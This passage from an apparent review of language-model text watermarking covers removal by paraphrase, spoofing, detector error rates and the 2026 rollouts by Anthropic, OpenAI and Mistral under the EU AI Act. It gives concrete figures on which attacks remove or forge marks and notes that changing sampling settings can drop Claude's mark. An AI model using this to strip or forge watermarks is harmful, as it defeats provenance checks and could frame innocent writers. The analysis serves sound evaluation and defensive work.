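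The z-score example from the description of KGW shows why rewording works. Half the vocabulary was green, and the 200-token text had 140 green tokens, which gave a z of about 5.7. Suppose someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, with replacements equally likely to be red or green.

With a fixed list, the 150 untouched tokens keep their colours, and 70 per cent of them, or 105, are green. The 50 new tokens add about 25 more. The total of 130 gives z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2, which is still above the threshold of 4.

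When one preceding token seeds the list, a position keeps its original colour only if both its own token and the one before it survive, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent. About 112 positions therefore keep the watermark's bias, and the other 88 are green only at the rate expected by chance. The expected total is about 122.5 green tokens, so z ≈ 3.2 and the detector misses the text. With a window of three, four neighbouring tokens must all survive, and z drops to about 1.8.

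In this example, an editor must replace about 29 per cent of the tokens to defeat the fixed list, but only 16 per cent to defeat the one-token window. The ratio is close to the factor of two that Zhao and colleagues proved for Unigram. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because z grows with the square root of the length. At 800 tokens, all the scores above would double, and even the one-token window would still be detectable after an editor replaced a quarter of the tokens.

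However, real paraphrasing changes far more than a quarter of the wording, and the changes aren't random. *WaterPark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran 12 attacks on 10 watermarks. Unigram resisted paraphrasing better than the others, as expected from the arithmetic. Even SIR, which is based on meaning, became less reliable as the paraphrasing grew heavier. Paraphrasing by a highly capable language model was the most effective attack overall. The paper recommends backing up a vulnerable watermark with a general detector trained to tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text.

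### Whether damage to the text protects the watermark

Dang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that removing a watermark damages the text. They report that WMremoval raised perplexity to between two and six times the unwatermarked baseline, so an attacker might escape detection only by ruining the text. Their main example doesn't match that description. For SemStamp on Mistral, perplexity rose sixfold, from 39.31 to 241, but the 39.31 was for text that already carried the watermark. The final figure is 68 times Mistral's unwatermarked baseline of 3.54.

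Perplexity is a poor measure of damage to text quality here too, because a paraphrase by one model will often have high perplexity under another without being badly written. A defender needs to know how many texts lose the watermark and remain usable.

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five general removal attacks on six watermarks and three instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters. It counted a removal as successful only if the detector found the watermark in the original text but not in the new version, and an automatic judge rated the new version's quality acceptable.

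This changed which attacks looked dangerous. On SynthID-Text output from two of the models, an attack that edits individual tokens removed the mark from 186 of 191 detected passages, but only 49 of the results were of acceptable quality, so the loss of quality does protect the watermark here. Having a language model rewrite the passage removed the mark from 178 of 192, and 170 of those were acceptable. On news-like web text, rewriting was the most successful method on average for all six watermarks, and it remained so when Li and colleagues made the quality standard stricter.

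Their results also suggest that any advantage a fixed list has against scattered edits matters little once a competent model rewrites the whole text. Rewriting removed the mark from 75 per cent of detected Unigram texts and 67 per cent of detected KGW texts written by Llama. For texts written by Mistral, the figures were 78 and 82 per cent. The quality judge was a language model, and no human annotators checked its scores, so some of the "acceptable" rewrites may have lost details that a careful reader would notice were gone. Even so, the loss of quality looks like a weak deterrent to removing watermarks from ordinary prose.

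A forensic test from July 2026 found even higher removal rates. Among texts that the detectors had initially caught, 846 paraphrase runs removed the watermark from every KGW and Unigram text and from 98.3 per cent of SynthID-Text ones. But the detectors had missed 70 to 83 per cent of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, whereas Li and colleagues' detectors caught at least 92 per cent of KGW texts on web prompts. The watermarks in the forensic test were evidently weak to begin with, and a text that barely passes the threshold needs few changes to fall below it. The test is therefore better evidence that a poorly configured watermark fails in normal use than that paraphrasing defeats a strong one. Both studies used the version of SynthID-Text in MarkLLM, an open research toolkit, rather than Google's production system, which may have different settings and a better detector.

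The damage that paraphrasing does to text may matter more to someone copying a model than to someone disguising an essay. The copier has to paraphrase a whole training set. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, this took about 32 hours on eight high-end processors, and the student model trained on the result was noticeably worse. A stronger paraphrasing model would probably do less damage, but a copier who already has a model that can rewrite the teacher's answers without loss has less reason to copy the teacher.

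### Forging the mark

An attacker may instead want to forge the watermark, which is called spoofing. Dang and colleagues survey spoofing attacks but did not test them. They judge that these attacks work only against certain kinds of watermark and usually need many queries, because the forger must first collect enough watermarked text to work out the watermarking rule.

A fixed list is the easiest rule to learn, because every watermarked text gives more evidence about the same division of the vocabulary. A forger faces the same learning problem as a student model, so a watermark that students inherit easily tends to be easy to forge.

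A stable link between the visible text and the favoured words helps a mark survive edits and pass into a student model, but it also helps a forger. A provider worried mainly about copying would therefore want a small window or none. A provider whose detector might be used to accuse people would want a larger window, even though light editing would then remove the mark more often.

A larger window does not guarantee protection against forgery, though. In a small trial on KGW, Li and colleagues found that the detector accepted 98 to 100 per cent of one spoofing method's texts as watermarked, whether the window was one token or three. Between 47 and 64 per cent also met the quality standard. The method relied on the watermarked model's token probabilities, which a provider can decline to reveal. The detector accepted at most 1 per cent of forgeries from another method, which lacked that access.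 The difference suggests that the information an interface exposes may matter as much as the watermark's design.

These results partly support the view that spoofing is demanding. But RLSpoofer, a 2026 spoofing method, needed only 100 training pairs, so a provider can't rely on data requirements to deter forgers.

A forged watermark can do more harm than a missing one when someone uses a detector's result as evidence. If a student strips the watermark from an essay, the teacher gets no evidence from the detector and is no worse off than before watermarks existed. But a forged watermark gives the teacher what looks like strong evidence against a student who did nothing wrong. A forger could also make a provider appear responsible for abusive or dangerous text that its model did not generate.

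A detector's false-positive rate measures only how often ordinary writing passes the threshold by chance, so a low rate does not protect against deliberate forgery. A skilled forgery can have a higher z-score than genuine watermarked text. Once forgery is a realistic possibility, guilty people can also plausibly claim that the watermark in their text was forged.

A genuine watermark can mislead because it can also survive malicious edits. In the 200-token example, replacing ten tokens leaves z above 5 with either a fixed list or a one-token window, yet ten words are enough to reverse a recommendation or insert a slander. The detector would still correctly indicate that most of the word choices came from the model, but it could not show that the model wrote the disputed sentence.

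Detectors can also mistake human writing for machine output when no one has forged a watermark. In the July 2026 forensic test, the SynthID-Text setup flagged 5.4 per cent of paraphrased human writing as machine-made. At that rate, a school checking 1,000 such essays would wrongly flag about 54.

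## What deployment requires, and what providers have deployed

To deploy a watermark, a provider must run it on every answer it sells. Dang and colleagues list several obstacles that they did not test. Watermarking adds computation for each token, and some schemes need extra trained models, so the overhead could become prohibitive for a busy chatbot. A scheme that works on English news text may fail in other languages or on other tasks. Providers also lack standard measures for comparing watermarks and have little guidance on which one suits which model.

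The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the scheme. KGW adds a quick calculation to each token, while SemStamp may generate many versions of a sentence before keeping one. Dang and colleagues also write that no systematic work formally guarantees a watermark's effectiveness. They overlook Zhao and colleagues' proof of how many edits Unigram can withstand, but Dang and colleagues want a broader guarantee that also limits the loss of quality.

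Their example of commercial reluctance is OpenAI, which built a text watermark for ChatGPT but withheld it. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the company's internal documents. According to that account, a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users the same month, 69 per cent expected cheating detection to produce false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

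OpenAI also had technical reasons. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said its detector worked well after small changes to the text but poorly after translation or rewriting by another model, which made it "trivial" to get around. The company also worried about the effect on people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

### The European duty to mark

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to make generated text identifiable in a machine-readable way, as OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) explains. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems launched earlier. Information Age notes an exception for very short text.

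A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June, according to its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the rules. The Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Signatories may also rely on the Code as evidence of compliance if the Commission and the AI Board, a body of the member states, assess it positively.

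The duty took effect before researchers had found a method that met all of Europe's criteria. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared existing watermarks with four European standards and found none that satisfied all of them. A study for the European Commission (2026) called the existing techniques promising. It used five criteria: how well a technique identifies AI text; how well the mark survives editing; how consistently the technique works and how hard the mark is to forge; how easily people can check for it; and whether one approach to detection could work for every provider's text.

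Providers are far from meeting the last criterion. Each has its own key and sometimes its own method, so a reader who wants to know whether any AI wrote a text would have to run it through every provider's detector.

### Anthropic's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a distribution-preserving version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

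The rollout has since reached older models. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark applies in the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the developer API, and most of the models also carry it when used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably if a customer changes the temperature or either of two settings that exclude unlikely tokens, so a customer could lose the mark by accident or on purpose.

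Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. It cites internal tests, for which it gives no figures, and Google's trial on Gemini users. The claim is plausible for a distribution-preserving watermark, but such marks can be hard to detect, as Nemecek and colleagues found with a simple detector. Anthropic gives no detection or false-positive rate in either of its explanations, so outsiders can't tell how much better its own detector performs.

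The company is more open about when the mark is weak, citing short texts and factual passages. Light editing probably won't remove the mark entirely, but a complete rewrite will.

Anthropic adds that the watermark "isn't applied" where a different word would break code. This is a simplification, because the sampling rule does not check which word is correct. The watermark has almost no effect where only one token is likely, as is usual in exact code. Where a right and a wrong function name are both likely, the key determines which one is chosen, though ordinary random sampling could pick the wrong one just as often. Published coding results would help here, since Nemecek and colleagues measured a loss on one model.

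Readers can also infer less about authorship from a detected watermark than they might expect. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, nearly all the words are still that person's, and the corrections may be too few for a detector to find the watermark. If Claude translates a journalist's Polish article into English, it chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the reporting and argument are the journalist's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) identified this as one of the two main limitations Anthropic had acknowledged.

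### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. The technical report's first author, Xiang Li, explained it in an interview with *China Science Daily*, published as Fan (樊, 2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If the model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is" with "warm" or "cold", half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over keys, the two words remain equally likely, so the scheme is distribution-preserving. Any single key still shifts the odds, and the detector looks for that shift.

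Unlike EXP or the Gumbel watermark, TextGrain leaves the choice of each word partly random once the key is fixed. It measures the lost randomness as a reduction in entropy and keeps that reduction within a set limit. In Li's example, the watermark turns an even choice between two words, which has 1 bit of entropy, into a 70–30 choice, which has about 0.88 bits. This removes about 0.12 bits, whereas a scheme that completely determined the word would remove the whole bit. A higher limit gives the detector a stronger signal but makes the answers less varied.

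OpenAI is rolling out its watermark more cautiously than Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would be watermarked by default in the EU within weeks. Outside the EU, OpenAI does not watermark text by default. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but OpenAI did not name those models or say what makes ChatGPT and Codex text eligible, so it is harder to tell which text is watermarked for OpenAI than for Claude.

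OpenAI published detection rates, which the press reported for a false-positive target of 1 per cent. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones. Rates were "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, which allow less choice of words. Editing lowered detection more than subject matter did. According to Fan, replacing a tenth of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 per cent.

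These losses are about what one would expect if the two or three preceding tokens seed each choice. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve and a token keeps its mark only when it and all the tokens in its window survive, a two-token window would reduce detection from 92 per cent to 65 and 22 per cent after the two levels of editing. A three-token window would reduce it to 55 and 13 per cent. The reported figures are close to these. The calculation is rough, because it treats each word as a single token and assumes that edits are random. But if it is right, textGrain has the same weakness to scattered edits as the KGW example.

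Fan reports that OpenAI found no meaningful loss of performance in tests of its Astra model with the watermark. Li also said that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese, whose vocabulary and text statistics differ. Dang and colleagues' concern about languages therefore still applies to a scheme now entering commercial use.

### When most alarms are false

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong if few of the texts it checks are watermarked. Suppose a platform checks one million texts of 200 tokens, of which 1 per cent are watermarked. At OpenAI's reported detection rate, the detector finds 8,000 of the 10,000 watermarked texts. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 990,000, or 9,900 texts. Only 8,000 of the 17,900 alarms are correct, a precision of 45 per cent.

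The same detector gives very different results as the share of watermarked texts changes:

| Share of texts with the watermark | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

An alarm is therefore strong evidence when half the texts in a collection come from the model, but weak evidence when almost none do. Editing weakens the evidence further because it removes correct alarms and leaves the false ones. If the detector found only 17 per cent of the watermarked texts in the third row, precision would fall from 45 to 15 per cent.

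*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, July 2026) makes the same point with a stricter detector. This follow-up, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, examines what a watermark needs in a large working system. Its example detector catches 90 per cent of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. If one text in a thousand is watermarked, only 47.4 per cent of the texts it flags carry the mark.

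A lower false-positive rate helps most when watermarked text is rare, and better methods may achieve one without missing too much watermarked text. In December 2026, the French developer Mistral published a watermark called Keyrings and a detector called TextOrca. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports that the detector found 91 to 95 per cent of watermarked 256-token answers at a false-positive target of 0.1 per cent. If 1 per cent of a million texts were watermarked, a detection rate of 91 per cent would give 9,100 correct alarms and 990 false ones, a precision of 90 per cent.

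That comparison is loose, since each company tested its own scheme on texts it chose. Keyrings did better than textGrain in Mistral's tests, while OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. A buyer or regulator can't rank the schemes with any confidence without a shared set of texts, models and editing tests. Dang and colleagues complained about this lack of common measures in 2025, and it remains a practical problem.

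Searching for several watermarks also raises the risk that an innocent writer is flagged. If a school ran one essay through ten companies' detectors, each with an independent 1 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 9.6 per cent. Phan and colleagues raise this problem for services that use many keys, and ask providers to report the error rate for the whole set of keys.

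### Speed, old keys and access to the detector

To make the general worry about computing overhead measurable, Phan and colleagues also ask in the follow-up how many tokens a service produces per second with the watermark on, how many extra model calls it makes, and how long the slowest 5 per cent of requests take. A scheme could be fast on average and still cause unacceptable delays at busy times.

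Speed no longer looks like a general obstacle. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and adds no tokens. Mistral designed Keyrings to work with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. But schemes that generate several candidate answers or sentences still need a lot of extra computation, as does the remedy Verma and colleagues proposed for the loss of safety.

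Keeping a watermark readable for years is a less familiar problem. A provider may need to replace its key, perhaps because someone has stolen it, but it must keep the old one to check older texts. A new model may also divide words into tokens differently, and a detector that uses the new tokenizer on an old text can fail to find the watermark. Phan and colleagues recommend that providers record the key, tokenizer and detector version used in each period, and the data used to set the threshold. Otherwise, two people who check the same essay a few years apart could get different results and be unable to find out why.

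Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic gives access to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil-society groups, along with some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation.

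There are good reasons to restrict access to detectors. With a public detector, a cheat could keep editing an essay until it was no longer flagged, and a forger could test fakes in the same way. OpenAI also mentions the risk of errors. But restricted access means that a person accused because of a watermark may be unable to repeat the test, and an auditor has to trust the provider's answer. Phan and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that would let a provider prove it had run the detector correctly without revealing the key, though a correctly run detector can still produce a false positive.

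### Who pays and who benefits

Drawing on recent work about incentives, Phan and colleagues explain why providers might not deploy a watermark even if it works. The provider pays for the engineering and computing and bears any loss of quality, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as teachers, publishers and platforms that want to know where a text came from. The provider may also lose business if customers can switch to a rival without a watermark. Each company might therefore refuse to go first, even if it would accept a watermark once its competitors had one.

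OpenAI's 2023 survey fits this account, since users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. A legal duty on every provider in the European market makes that situation less likely. OpenAI began its rollout about two months after the duty took effect, while still describing text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic also gives compliance as its reason. The law therefore seems to have influenced these companies' decisions more than any new confidence in the technology.

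Its reach is limited, however. CEPA, an American policy institute, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI text. The United Nations University described Anthropic's worldwide watermark as a case of the "Brussels effect", in which a European rule shapes a product everywhere because one version is cheaper to run than several. OpenAI's regional default shows that providers can do otherwise, and Anthropic says it is still looking at other approaches. A duty on providers can also do little about someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer, because the schemes now in commercial use work in the software that samples each token, and whoever controls that software can remove them.

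Requiring providers to watermark text also gives them little reason to want a strong mark. Strengthening a watermark can reduce the quality or variety of the text, and some customers object to having one at all. CREATe, a copyright research centre, reports complaints from small businesses and online communities about Claude's watermark. It also reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, has released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Providers therefore have reason to choose the gentlest mark that satisfies regulators, so the mark's strength depends largely on how strictly regulators require it to be detectable after ordinary editing.

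The incentive problem is smaller when watermarks are used to detect model stealing, the purpose that most concerned Dang and colleagues, because the provider itself benefits from catching a copier. But Anthropic does not mention copying in its explanations, and experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that the published form of SynthID-Text would rarely reveal copying in new text from a student model.
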